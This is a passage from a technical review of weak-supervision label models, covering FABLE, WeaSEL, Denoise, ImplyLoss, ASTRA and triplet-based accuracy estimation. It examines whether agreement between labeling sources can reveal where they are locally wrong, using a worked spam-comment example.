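Two details of the model affect how far we can read its output as local accuracy. First, Zhang and colleagues normalise the weights over all classes and patterns together, whereas the formula for $w_{km}$ above normalises them within each class, as local accuracy requires. In the original version, the weights for a comment might add up to 0.8 over the "spam" patterns and 0.2 over the "not spam" patterns, so the text would favour spam by 4 to 1 before any source voted. Part of FABLE's gain could come from this direct effect of the text on the label rather than from better estimates of the sources.

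The second is the prior, the model's starting assumption about accuracies. Zhang and colleagues express it as imaginary votes. For each source, class and pattern, they set the number of imaginary correct votes to $N \times M \times 1000$, where $N$ is the number of inputs, and add one imaginary vote for each possible mistake. Taken as printed, that is $3000N$ imaginary correct votes, while a source can cast at most $N$ real ones. Even a source that was always wrong would keep an estimated accuracy above 99.9%. The model can still weight sources differently, because a source with an estimated error rate of 0.03% gets less weight than one with 0.001%, but these estimates are not reliable measures of how often a source is right.

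### Fitting the mixture

Zhang and colleagues fit FABLE by variational inference, which updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding its estimates of the others fixed. This is fast when each update has a simple formula. A Gaussian process starts from a bell-shaped distribution over the scores $f_{km}$, and its update is simple if combining that distribution with the evidence gives another bell shape. The formula for the weights prevents this because it puts every score inside a sigmoid and divides by a sum of sigmoids.

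Auxiliary variables get around the problem. They are extra random quantities, chosen so that averaging over them gives back the original formula, while for any fixed values of them the evidence is bell-shaped in the scores. FABLE needs three sets:

- The first removes the division, using the identity $1/z = \int_0^\infty e^{-tz}\,dt$ with $t$ as the new variable.
- The second turns the exponentials that this creates into products of sigmoids.
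- The third writes each sigmoid as a mixture of bell shapes.

None of them has any meaning in terms of comments or sources.

The other obstacle is dataset size. The Gaussian process compares every input with every other, so with $N$ inputs, each update inverts an $N \times N$ matrix once for every class and pattern. AG News, a collection of 120,000 news articles in four classes, would need twelve inversions at each step, each of a matrix with 14.4 billion entries. FABLE uses the Lanczos algorithm to build a low-rank approximation of the inverse from a small number of directions. The approximation loses little accuracy if many articles have nearly the same similarities to all the others. Zhang and colleagues report that it makes the inversion at least ten times faster, but they still list large datasets as a limitation.

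### When do the features help?

Zhang and colleagues ran two tests on synthetic data. In both, each data point lies in a plane and belongs to one of four classes. There are eight sources, two for each class. A source votes for its class if one coordinate of the point is close enough to the class average, and otherwise abstains.

The first test varied the number of data points from 1,000 to 20,000. EBCC and a simpler predecessor without patterns became much less accurate as the data grew, while FABLE stayed stable and consistently beat majority vote. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the older models getting stuck in bad solutions, which FABLE avoids by requiring similar inputs to have similar patterns.

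The prior could also explain the difference. Every source in this test votes for only one class, and all three models ignore abstentions. The votes therefore perfectly fit a table of error rates in which a source votes for class 1 whatever the true class, which would make its votes uninformative. Only the prior belief that votes are usually right rules this table out. FABLE's prior gets stronger as the dataset grows, whereas a prior of fixed strength loses influence as votes accumulate. Zhang and colleagues ran the older models at their default settings. If the default priors don't strengthen in the same way, the prior could produce the observed difference even if the features contributed nothing. Running EBCC with FABLE's prior would settle the question.

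In a second test, Zhang and colleagues examined when features are useful. They generated 50 datasets of 1,000 points and varied the distance from the class average within which each source votes. For each dataset, they measured how strongly the correctness of a source's votes depends on the coordinates, averaged this over the eight sources, and compared it with FABLE's gain over EBCC. The correlation is 0.469 in the paper's results section and 0.496 in its introduction, so the dependence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the gain.

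That is modest support for the idea behind the model. A source that votes further from the class average also has higher coverage and makes more mistakes, and these changes may also have affected the gain. The measure requires true labels, so someone with only unlabeled data can't use it to decide whether FABLE is worth trying.

Real data shows some sign of the same effect. On CDR, the chemical–disease task, EBCC gave one pattern far more weight than the others and did much worse than FABLE. Zhang and colleagues suspect that two sources with unusually high coverage caused this, because they vote on more varied inputs and so their accuracy varies more.

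### Training the weights and the end model together

FABLE is still a separate first stage, which finishes before the end model starts. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, trained both at once. Their method, WeaSEL, has an encoder network $e$ that takes the features $x$ and all the votes $\lambda$ and outputs one score for each of the $m$ sources. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

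$$\theta(\lambda, x) = \sqrt{m}\;\mathrm{Softmax}(\tau\, e(\lambda, x)).$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how concentrated the weights are. With $\tau$ near zero, every source gets the same weight. WeaSEL then adds up the weights behind each label $c$ and applies a second softmax to the totals:

$$s_c = \sum_{i\,:\,\lambda_i = c} \theta_i(\lambda, x), \qquad y_e(c) = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'})}.$$

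Suppose the two rules vote "spam" on a comment under a software tutorial and the worker votes "not spam". If the encoder gives the worker 80% of the weight and each rule 10%, the totals are 1.39 for "not spam" and 0.35 for "spam", and the probability of "not spam" is 74%. In the two-region example, the worker is right in 80% of such cases.

The end model $f$ takes only the features and outputs its own label probabilities $y_f$. Training minimises

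$$\mathrm{CE}(y_f, \mathrm{sg}(y_e)) + \mathrm{CE}(y_e, \mathrm{sg}(y_f)),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, with the prediction first and the target second. The stop-gradient sg leaves a value unchanged but treats it as a constant when the algorithm works out how to adjust the networks. The first term therefore trains only the end model to match the weighted vote, and the second trains only the encoder to match the end model. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder could also reduce the first term by moving its own label to full certainty on whichever class the end model already favours.

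The encoder thus learns the weights from agreement with the end model. A source gains weight on an input if its vote matches the label that the end model predicts from the features. A randomly initialized encoder gives nearly equal weights, so training starts close to a majority vote. Rühling Cachay and colleagues restrict the encoder to weighting votes because two unconstrained networks could agree on labels unrelated to the task. They acknowledge that degenerate solutions remain possible, and they use a small validation set with gold labels for early stopping.

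### How much does the encoder use the input?

Rühling Cachay and colleagues changed one component of WeaSEL at a time on four tasks. In ProfTeacher, the task is to distinguish biographies of professors from those of teachers. The other three tasks are to classify the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB, with two sets of rules) and product reviews (Amazon).

| Version (end model's F1, average of five runs) | ProfTeacher, 99 sources | IMDB, 136 sources | IMDB, 12 sources | Amazon, 175 sources |
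|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full WeaSEL | 86.8 | 82.1 | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| Encoder takes only the votes | 85.6 | 82.1 | 75.9 | 86.6 |
| Linear encoder | 81.9 | 80.0 | 73.2 | 82.6 |
| Separate sigmoid for each weight | 85.5 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 86.9 |
| Negative weights allowed | 71.9 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| No stop-gradient | 80.4 | 76.2 | 71.0 | 79.3 |

Removing the input features from the encoder made no difference on two tasks and lowered the score by 1.2 and 1.4 points on the others. (The paper's text gives the maximum loss as 1.2.) The 1.2-point loss is smaller than the spread between runs of the reduced version. In a separate set of runs, an encoder left at its random starting values scored 2.3 to 4.4 points below a trained one on these tasks. Most of what the encoder learns therefore seems not to require the input features.

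The weights can still differ between inputs, because they can change with the pattern of votes. The votes of 175 keyword rules roughly summarize a text by showing which keywords match, so the encoder may be able to infer from the votes alone that a review is about books or kitchen equipment. With 12 rules the summary is much cruder, which could explain why the features helped there. In the two-region spam example, three votes give almost no information about whether a comment was posted under a music video or a tutorial, so the features would be essential.

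A linear encoder lost 2.1 to 4.9 points. In such an encoder, each vote and feature shifts a source's score by a fixed amount, whatever the other votes and features are, so it can't learn, for instance, that a link is suspicious only alongside a certain phrase. An encoder with one hidden layer recovered most of the loss, and adding more than the standard two hidden layers brought no improvement.

The synthetic tests give more dramatic results, but they measure a different ability. In one of them, a source copies ProfTeacher's true labels and up to 2,000 other sources all repeat the same coin flips. WeaSEL's end model performs as well as one trained directly on the true labels, while Snorkel and the triplet methods do no better than chance. No classifier can predict coin flips from a biography, so WeaSEL's encoder and end model can only agree by following the accurate source. The older models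 treat the perfect agreement among the coin-flip sources as a sign of accuracy.

When the coin flips are independent, WeaSEL still finds the accurate source among up to ten random ones, while the older methods fail with three. Their independence assumption holds here, but they fail because only one source carries any information. Its expected agreement with each random source is $1 \times 0 = 0$, and the random sources' expected agreement with each other is also zero, so the triplet formula divides zero by zero. WeaSEL can also use the text as evidence.

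In another test, Rühling Cachay and colleagues took the IMDB rule that votes "positive" on the word "excellent" and made it vote "negative" on all other reviews. They added up to ten copies of this fake source, and WeaSEL's performance didn't fall. This test is harder than the coin-flip test in one respect, because the votes depend on the text and an end model could learn to imitate them. All three experiments show that WeaSEL can reject a bad source. But they measure only the end model's overall performance after useless or misleading sources are added, so they don't test whether WeaSEL can recognise where a mostly good source fails.

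### Relative weight and absolute accuracy

WeaSEL's authors call the encoder's outputs accuracy scores, but a weight and an accuracy are different quantities. Every output of a softmax is positive and together they add up to 1, so

$$\theta_i(\lambda, x) > 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{m} \theta_i(\lambda, x) = \sqrt{m}$$

on every input. Adding the same constant to all of the encoder's scores leaves the weights unchanged. Three excellent sources and three useless ones therefore get identical weights if they are equally excellent or equally useless. The weights rank the sources on an input, and they can't express that all of them are bad there.

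When every source votes, this fixes the probability that the model assigns to a unanimous label. With three sources, the total weight behind the label is always $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which gives a probability of 85%. In the two-region spam example, a unanimous label is right 99.7% of the time under music videos and 80% under tutorials, and no encoder of this kind can produce either figure.

In a two-class task, WeaSEL's weight for a source plays the role of the log odds that the source is right. By Bayes' rule, the correct values under music videos are 2.2 for each rule and 1.4 for the worker, a total of 5.8. Under tutorials they are 0, 0 and 1.4. The correct total is therefore about four times as large under music videos as under tutorials, but WeaSEL holds the total constant at a value that Rühling Cachay and colleagues chose because it worked well.

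Abstentions loosen this constraint. Weight on a source that doesn't vote has no effect on the label, so the encoder can lower the label's probability by moving weight there. Suppose there are ten sources and only the link rule votes. Its weight can be anything between nearly 0 and 3.16, which puts the probability of its label between 50% and 96%. But moving weight this way makes the abstaining sources look reliable, so anyone reading the weights as accuracies would be misled in a different way. The encoder also can't do this with sources that vote on every input, such as language models answering a prompt.

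A separate sigmoid for each source allows all the weights to be low together. In the table, this version scored within 1.3 points of the original on the real tasks. It was less robust with thousands of duplicated coin flippers, which is why Rühling Cachay and colleagues preferred softmax. Even with a sigmoid, a weight near zero means only that the source's vote has little effect on agreement, and training never compares that weight with how often the source is right.

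Allowing negative weights, which would let the encoder treat a source as misleading, reduced F1 by 10 to 19 points. Rühling Cachay and colleagues think joint training must assume that sources are better than guessing to avoid trivial solutions. Like Liger, WeaSEL therefore can't recognise a source that is worse than guessing in some region.

### Scores trained on the model's own labels

An earlier network shows how much depends on the choice of supervision. Ren, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification*, proposed a method that later papers call Denoise. It computes a score for source $j$ on text $i$ as

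$$q_{ij} = \mathrm{Softmax}_j\big(W_2^\top \tanh(W_1(\tilde y_{ij} + B_i))\big),$$

where $\tilde y_{ij}$ is the source's vote, $B_i$ is the text's BERT embedding, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. Training goes in a loop:

1. Take the majority vote as the first set of labels.
2. Train the network so that votes weighted by $q_{ij}$ predict the current labels.
3. Average each source's scores over the dataset, which gives one weight per source.
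4. Use these averaged weights in a new vote, take the result as the next set of labels, and return to step 2.

A second classifier learns from the same labels and covers the texts on which no source votes. Ren and colleagues train both parts without gold labels.

The scores vary with the text, but they are trained on labels that come first from a majority vote and later from weights that are the same for every input. The scores are therefore unlikely to reflect a source's failure in one region. In the two-region spam example, all three sources agree with the majority on exactly 75% of comments under tutorials, although only the worker does better than chance there. Nothing in the first round of training favors the worker in that region.

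Ren and colleagues illustrate the method with a restaurant review in which the writer's husband was pleased with the place, the staff were friendly and the meal was awful. Two rules vote "positive" because of "pleased" and "friendly", and one votes "negative" because of "awful". Denoise gives the positive rules a score of 0.1074 each and the negative rule 0.2482, so the negative vote correctly outweighs the two positive ones, though narrowly. The three scores don't add up to 1 because the softmax also covers the sources that abstained.

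The two positive rules have identical scores because the formula, as printed, uses the same $W_1$ and $W_2$ for every source and doesn't include the source's identity. Any two sources that cast the same vote on the same text must therefore get the same score. The network has learned that a negative vote suits this review better than a positive one. That is useful, but it is closer to classifying the review than to judging how reliable the "pleased" rule is on it.

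Removing the denoiser reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 5.6 points on the five tasks that Ren and colleagues used. This removed both the averaged weights and the text-dependent scores, so the result doesn't show how much the scores contribute on their own.

### Learning reliability from some gold labels

A small set of gold labels directly shows whether a source was right or wrong on some inputs. In *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars*, Awasthi, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) asked people to supply each rule together with an exemplar, the labeled example that inspired it. For example, someone who reads a positive review of a phone might write a rule that labels any review containing "highly recommend" as positive. The rule would mislabel a review that says "I would highly recommend this phone if the service were better."

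ImplyLoss trains two networks. One is an ordinary classifier, which assigns probability $P(\ell_j \mid x)$ to rule $j$'s label $\ell_j$. The other takes an input and a rule's identity and outputs $r_j(x)$, the probability that the rule applies to that input. A rule's label must be right where the rule applies, but it may also be right by luck elsewhere, so $r_j(x)$ is best understood as a lower limit on the rule's local accuracy. Each rule has its own sigmoid, so the values of $r_j(x)$ can all be low at once.

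The gold labels supervise $r_j$ in three ways. It should be 1 on the rule's exemplar and 0 wherever the rule contradicts a gold label. Where rule and gold label agree, a weaker penalty pulls it towards 1. For unlabeled inputs on which the rule votes, Awasthi and colleagues add the implication loss:

$$-\log\big(1 - r_j(x)\,(1 - P(\ell_j \mid x))\big).$$

The loss is large only when the method trusts the rule and the classifier gives the rule's label a low probability. If $r_j$ is 0.9 and that probability is 10%, the loss is 1.66. Lowering $r_j$ to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.09, but so does raising the probability to 90%, so the loss can't be used to tell which of the two was wrong. The loss would also be zero if the method distrusted every rule completely on every input, so the gold labels and exemplars have to prevent that.

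Awasthi and colleagues also checked the reliability scores directly, which is rare in this literature. They discarded a rule's vote whenever the network predicted that the rule didn't apply, and measured what fraction of the remaining votes on test data were correct. One task, sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for, had only 68 gold labels for training, plus 500 for choosing settings. Precision on that task rose from 64% to 98%, and it ended above 91% on all five datasets. The network must have discarded at least a third of the votes on the question task to achieve that increase, and the precision figures don't show how many of the discarded votes were correct.

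The exemplars contributed little. When Awasthi and colleagues removed the term that uses them, performance changed by −0.7 to +0.3 points on the four datasets they tried. Most of the benefit must come from the other gold labels and the implication loss, so knowing which example inspired a rule may help less than one would expect.

### When agreement and gold labels compete

Karamanolakis, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, combined gold labels with a reward for agreement. Their method, ASTRA, alternates between a student, which classifies the text, and a teacher, which combines the student's prediction with the rules' votes. The teacher gives each rule the weight

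$$a_j(x) = \sigma\big(g(h(x))^\top e_j\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the student's internal representation of the input, $g$ is a small network and $e_j$ is a learned vector for the rule. The student gets a weight $a_S(x)$ in the same way. If $n$ rules vote, the teacher's label is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n+1}\Big[\sum_j a_j(x)\,q_j + a_S(x)\,p_S(x) + \Big(n + 1 - \sum_j a_j(x) - a_S(x)\Big)u\Big].$$

Here $q_j$ is the vote of rule $j$, $p_S$ is the student's prediction and $u$ gives every class the same probability. Any weight not given to the rules or the student goes to $u$, so ASTRA can represent an input on which no source is reliable. If three rules vote "spam" and the student is undecided, weights of 0.9 for the rules give an 84% probability of spam, and weights of 0.1 give 54%. In WeaSEL, the probability from a unanimous vote of three sources can't vary over such a range.

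For example, one question asks what percentage of the human body is water. Three rules and the student each predict the type of answer. ASTRA gives a weight of 0.2 to the one rule that correctly predicts a number and zero to the other two rules and the student. The formula then assigns 21% to "number" and 16% to each of the other five types, so ASTRA picks the right type with very little confidence.

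Two terms supervise the weights. On inputs with gold labels, a cross-entropy term penalises a teacher's label that differs from the gold label. On unlabeled inputs, a second term penalises the entropy of $q(x)$, a measure of its uncertainty. Karamanolakis and colleagues show that when two rules agree and a third disagrees, the entropy penalty is lowest with weights of 1 for the two and 0 for the third. Under software tutorials, this would mean trusting the phrase rule and the link rule whenever they outvote the worker, although their label is right in only 20% of those cases. The entropy term also discourages giving weight to $u$, the feature that lets ASTRA distrust every source.

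The gold labels have to correct this, but few of them may be relevant. ASTRA had 100 gold labels for the real spam task. If half of them came from tutorials and the rules outvoted the worker on a quarter of those, about a dozen comments would show that the rules are wrong there.

In the experiments, removing the entropy term lowered average accuracy over several datasets from 88.1% to 86.9%. Accuracy fell to 85.3% when the teacher couldn't use the student's predictions. Karamanolakis and colleagues point out that, on average, 40% of the inputs had no votes and 66% had fewer than two, so agreement between rules was often unavailable as evidence. The student fills those gaps, much as borrowed votes do in Liger. The main ablations don't include a version with a single weight per rule, which would test local reliability most directly.

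The gold labels also matter for any comparison between these methods:

| Method | What supervises the score | Can all voting sources score low together? | Gold labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | Fit to the votes, with a strong prior that sources are right | In principle, but the prior prevents it | None |
| WeaSEL | Agreement between the weighted vote and the end model | Only if other sources abstain | 250 to 2,811, to choose settings and stop training |
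| Denoise | Its own labels, starting from majority vote | Only if other sources abstain | None in training |
| ImplyLoss | Gold labels, exemplars and consistency with a classifier | Yes | 68 to 1,842 in training, plus a validation set |
| ASTRA | Gold labels and low entropy | Yes | 68 to 1,842 in training |

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Label models that ignore the input are still in use. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), which is about generating labeling functions automatically, defines a label model as a function of the votes alone, as data programming did ten years earlier.

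*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) gives an interval for each label's probability, which indicates how far to trust a pseudolabel. The interval is closer to an absolute measure of trust than a set of relative weights is, since a wide interval can show that the label remains uncertain even when the sources agree.

*Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) gives a practical reason for keeping weights fixed. Its label model learns how to combine the sources from a small annotated dataset, so the developers chose a simple model to avoid overfitting. The model treats the sources as independent and gives each possible output of a source, including abstention, one weight for all inputs. The sources are not fully independent, but the developers found in their experience that minor violations make little difference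 to the final ranking model. Weights that varied with the input would have required estimating many more parameters from the same annotations.

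## Can agreement between sources reveal where they are wrong?

Without gold labels, a label model can only compare a source's votes with other sources' votes, or with the predictions of an end model trained on those votes. This works well on inputs where most sources are good, but is much less reliable where they fail. Some failures produce exactly the votes that reliable sources would.

The triplet method recovers the accuracies within a region if four conditions hold there:

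- at least three sources are informative, meaning that they don't merely guess;
- these sources are conditionally independent within the region;
- something other than the votes settles the sign;
- the region has enough inputs to measure the agreements precisely.

### Why it takes three sources

If a single rule marks 70% of some kind of comment as spam, it could be that 70% of those comments are spam and the rule is always right, or that all of them are spam and the rule misses 30%. Research on label noise describes such errors with a matrix $T(x)$, whose entry $(i, j)$ is the probability that input $x$ with true label $i$ receives noisy label $j$. According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), most work assumes that this matrix is the same for every input. Methods that let it vary need either other assumptions, such as a limit on the noise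 rate or noise that depends on parts of the input, or extra information about the matrix.

Two sources aren't enough to determine the accuracies either. If $a_1a_2 = 0.36$, both sources may have an accuracy parameter of 0.6, or one may have 1 and the other 0.36. A third source supplies the missing equations. *InstanT* (2023) restates a proof by Liu and colleagues that three informative noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to determine $T(x)$, even when the error rates differ between classes.

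The proof uses Kruskal's theorem, which gives conditions under which three observed variables determine how a hidden one affects them. Each source has a table with one row per true label, and each row lists the probability of each vote given that label. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number $r$ such that every set of $r$ rows is linearly independent. For $k$ classes, the three ranks must add up to at least $2k + 2$. With two classes, an informative source has rank 2, while a source that guesses has two identical rows and therefore rank 1. The ranks must then add up to 6, so all three sources must be informative. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies the theorem to inputs with several labels, using noisy versions of two other labels as the extra sources, but it assumes that the noise doesn't vary with the input.

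*Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) extends the argument to many sources by splitting them into three groups and treating each group as a single source. The guarantee is "generic", meaning it holds for all parameter values except a negligible set. With only three sources, the guarantee excludes the case where one source performs at chance, even though a local model should detect this case. Larger groups are safer because, in a two-class task, a group is informative if any of its members is.

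These results also require knowing how often each combination of votes occurs at $x$. A labeling function always returns the same vote on the same comment, so its accuracy on a single comment is either 0 or 1. Every agreement on a single comment is 1 or −1, so the triplet formula gives all three sources perfect accuracy even if they contradict each other. Local accuracy is therefore useful only as an average over similar inputs.

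### Agreement in regions where sources fail

The following cases show what the triplet method reports with unlimited data.

| Case | True accuracies | Pairwise agreements | Estimated accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = (0.8, 0.8, 0.6)$ | 90%, 90%, 80% | 0.64, 0.48, 0.48 | 90%, 90%, 80% |
| $a = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$ | 60%, 60%, 80% | 0.04, 0.12, 0.12 | 60%, 60%, 80% |
| $a = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ | 50%, 90%, 80% | 0, 0, 0.48 | 50%, undetermined, undetermined |
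| $a = (0, 0, 0.6)$ | 50%, 50%, 80% | 0, 0, 0 | undetermined |
| $a = (-0.6, -0.6, -0.6)$ | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| All three follow one misleading clue | 58%, 58%, 58% | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 90%, 90%, 90% |

(The agreements are for sources 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3.)

When two of the three sources guess, the votes can't identify the good one, because the agreements would be zero whichever source was good, and also if all three guessed. Measured agreements are rarely exactly zero, so the formula still returns a number. With 100 inputs, chance alone produces agreements of about 0.1 in size, and three agreements of 0.1 give every source an estimated accuracy of 66%. With 10,000 inputs, chance agreements are about 0.01 and the estimate drops to 55%. More data therefore moves the good source's estimate toward 50%, even though its true accuracy is 80%.

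With $a = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$, the accuracies are recoverable in principle, but calculating the third source's accuracy involves dividing by an agreement of only 0.04. With 100 inputs, the standard error of that agreement is about 0.10, so the estimated agreement is negative about a third of the time. With 10,000 inputs, the standard error falls to 0.01. The errors in all three agreements together then give the third source's estimated accuracy a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

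With $a = (0.8, 0.8, 0.6)$, about 140 inputs give the same precision. The third source is right 80% of the time in both cases, but estimating its accuracy takes about 70 times as much data when the other two sources are weak. With 100 gold labels, the standard error would be 4 points in either region, because counting a source's mistakes directly doesn't depend on the other sources. One gold label is therefore as informative as about 1.3 unlabeled inputs where the other sources are strong and more than 90 where they are weak.

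Abstentions further increase the amount of data needed. If two rules each vote on 16% of comments, independently of each other, both vote on 2.6%. Getting 10,000 comments on which both vote would take about 390,000 comments in that region alone.

### One unknown sign per region

When three independent sources are each wrong 80% of the time and all vote "spam", the method assigns a 98.5% probability to a label that is right 1.5% of the time. More data can't help, because reliable sources could have produced the same votes.

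If only one source is misleading, the votes do show that something is wrong. With $a = (0.6, 0.6, -0.6)$, the first two sources usually agree with each other and disagree with the third. One fact from outside the votes, such as that the first source beats guessing in this region, then determines all three signs. Liger can't use the signs of the agreements, because Chen and colleagues take their absolute values.

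A label model with ten regions has ten signs to settle, instead of the single sign in a model for the whole dataset. In *Interactive Weak Supervision*, Boecking and colleagues ask experts to judge whether a labeling function beats random guessing on the inputs where it votes. These judgments can settle the overall sign, but they concern the function's average accuracy across regions. Suppose a rule is right on 90% of its votes in one region and 20% in another, and the first region supplies four fifths of its votes. The rule is right 76% of the time overall, so an expert would correctly approve it, but its sign would still be wrong in the second region.

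Very few gold labels can determine the sign if the sources are otherwise informative and independent. In the case with three misleading sources, when all three agree on a comment, the gold label differs from theirs 98.5% of the time, so checking one such comment is usually enough. One label per region could therefore remove much of the risk of getting the sign wrong.

### When every source follows the same clue

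In the last row of the table, each source is slightly better than guessing, so settling the sign doesn't help. Suppose that under some videos a link suggests spam, but this clue is right only 60% of the time. All three sources follow the clue, except that each independently goes against it on 10% of comments. Each source is then right on 58% of comments ($0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4$), and each pair has an agreement of 0.64. From these agreements, the triplet method estimates each source's accuracy as 90%.

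That figure is correct only as a measure of how accurately the sources detect links. The formula measures how well votes track whatever hidden two-valued variable makes them independent, and we cannot tell from the votes whether that variable is the true label. Sources therefore appear more reliable the more consistently they share a misleading clue.

A fourth source allows a partial check. If all four are conditionally independent, then

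$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_3\lambda_4] = \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_4],$$

because both sides equal $a_1a_2a_3a_4$. If only sources 1 and 2 share errors, the left side is too large and the equation fails. But if all four follow the same clue, it holds perfectly.

The same limit applies to methods that learn dependencies from votes. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) does this under the singleton separator set assumption, which roughly requires that groups of dependent sources be linked to each other only through the true label. A clue that every source follows also links the groups, so it violates the assumption.

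### Smaller regions remove only some dependence

Smaller regions reduce the dependence that arises when sources are strong and weak in the same places. In the two-region example, a perfect split removes the entire 0.16 surplus in agreement between the two rules. Clusters that are 80% pure leave a surplus of 0.10, and they would have to be about 97% pure to remove nine tenths of the original surplus.

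Splitting doesn't remove dependence between sources that use the same clue on the same comment. If two rules both search for "http", they will share errors however narrowly one defines the region. Splitting also leaves less data for each estimate. This is a bigger problem in regions with weak sources, where a detailed picture would be most useful, because estimates there need the most data.

*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a label model omits dependencies between sources, estimating the sources' accuracies from their votes adds an error that no amount of unlabeled data removes. For $m$ sources with $d$ unmodeled dependencies, this error is of order $d/m$. Estimating accuracies from gold labels avoids it. In both cases, a separate error remains because the model still treats the sources as independent when it combines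 their votes.

As a correction, they propose taking the median over all pairs of partners, which is also an option in FlyingSquid. If most pairs are free of dependence, the distorted estimates fall to one side and the median falls among the undistorted ones. With enough data, the correction removes the extra error when there are more than five sources and $d < (m-1)(m-2)/4$. The proof also assumes that each source depends on at most one other.

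That last assumption matters for local failures, which may affect many rules of the same type. Suppose five of ten sources share a weak spot. Those five form ten dependent pairs, well below the limit of 18. But each of the five has 36 possible pairs of partners, and only ten of those lie entirely outside the group. The other 26 inflate the estimate, so the median is too high as well.

On a sentiment task with 40,000 training reviews, F1 was 64.8 using votes alone and 68.1 with the median correction. Estimating the accuracies from 40,000 gold labels gave 71.8, so the correction closed about half the gap. Using only 120 gold labels gave 68.9, slightly higher than the correction achieved with all 40,000 unlabeled reviews. Combining the two kinds of estimate gave 69.6. These estimates were for the whole dataset, and estimating accuracies separately for ten regions would require gold labels in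 each.

Modeling the dependencies explicitly can make the end model worse. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, tested this on film reviews with 135 word-based rules and on biographies with 85. They used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies, such as the one between a rule for "worth" and a rule for "not worth", and added them to the label model in order of strength. On the reviews, the first few raised the end model's ROC-AUC (the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by less than half a point. Adding more than a handful lowered the ROC-AUC by up to 8 points compared with ignoring dependencies, and learning the dependencies from the votes also hurt performance.

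Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the sources were already close to independent, and they point out that complex models often need more data. They also prove that a pseudolabel changes by at most half the total change in the accuracy weights plus a quarter of the total strength of the modeled dependencies. This limit grows with the total strength of the dependencies, so many weak ones can together have a large effect. A model that learned separate dependencies in every region would have many more parameters and less data for each, so the same problem would probably be worse.

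### Networks trained to agree

A neural network can use more of the input than the triplet method, but training it for agreement doesn't remove these ambiguities. Rühling Cachay and colleagues justify WeaSEL's training by hypothesizing that the features, the true label and the combined votes are usually correlated, because people design the features and rules with the task in mind. Even if this correlation holds across a dataset, it can fail in one region.

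If every source bases its votes on links in some region, the encoder and end model can agree by learning to detect links there. Even having a good source may not prevent this. An end model that reads comments under software tutorials can predict the phrase rule's vote perfectly, but it can't predict the crowd worker's random mistakes. Even a model that knew every true label would match the worker on only 80% of those comments. Training for agreement therefore favours the most predictable source, which may not be the most accurate.

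This doesn't have to happen in practice, and WeaSEL withstood copied and random sources in its paper's tests. But its loss function has no term that distinguishes correct agreement from a shared mistake, so the degenerate solutions acknowledged in the paper remain possible.

### Intervals instead of estimates

One response to these ambiguities is to assume that sources are better than random. This determines the sign, but it can't identify the good source when the other two guess. The three sources that follow the misleading clue all satisfy the assumption, so it doesn't resolve that case either. Gold labels from the region address all three problems, but the number of labels needed grows with the number of regions. Another option is to compute the range of answers consistent with the evidence instead of a single estimate.

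Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, compute such ranges without assuming that sources are independent. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose quantities that describe the sources' behaviour over the whole dataset, such as each source's error rate, its abstention rate and how often it disagrees with the majority.
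2. Estimate each quantity and a margin of error. Abstentions and disagreements can be counted exactly from the votes. Error rates need gold labels or prior knowledge, and the experiments used 100 gold labels.
3. Consider every way of assigning label probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ to the $n$ inputs that keeps all these quantities within their margins.
4. For any group of inputs $I$ and label $y$, find the lowest and highest possible values of the group's average probability,

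$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} p_i(y).$$

These two values are the ends of the interval, and finding them is a linear optimization problem. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true share of label $y$ in the group if none of the margins is too small. If all the margins are large enough with 95% probability, then the intervals for all groups and labels simultaneously contain the true shares with at least 95% probability. A user can therefore look at one interval and then choose a more interesting subgroup to examine without weakening the guarantee.

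The two-region example shows what this can reveal. Suppose gold labels have established that each rule is wrong on 30% of all comments and the worker on 20%. The rules outvote the worker on 21% of comments, and on another 34% the worker and one rule outvote the other rule. Let $u$ be the share of all comments on which only the worker is right, $t$ the share on which all three are wrong, and $v$ the share on which only the phrase rule is right. The share on which only the link rule is right is also $v$, because the two rules have equal error rates and are outvoted equally often. Then

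$$t + u + 0.17 = 0.30, \qquad t + (0.21 - u) + 2v = 0.20.$$

Therefore, $u = 0.07 + v$ and $t = 0.06 - v$. No share can be negative, so $u$ lies between 7% and 13% of all comments. This means that when the rules outvote the worker, their label is correct between 38% and 67% of the time. The true figure is 50%, but the standard label model estimates 84%. The interval shows that this estimate is too high, without any assumption about independence.

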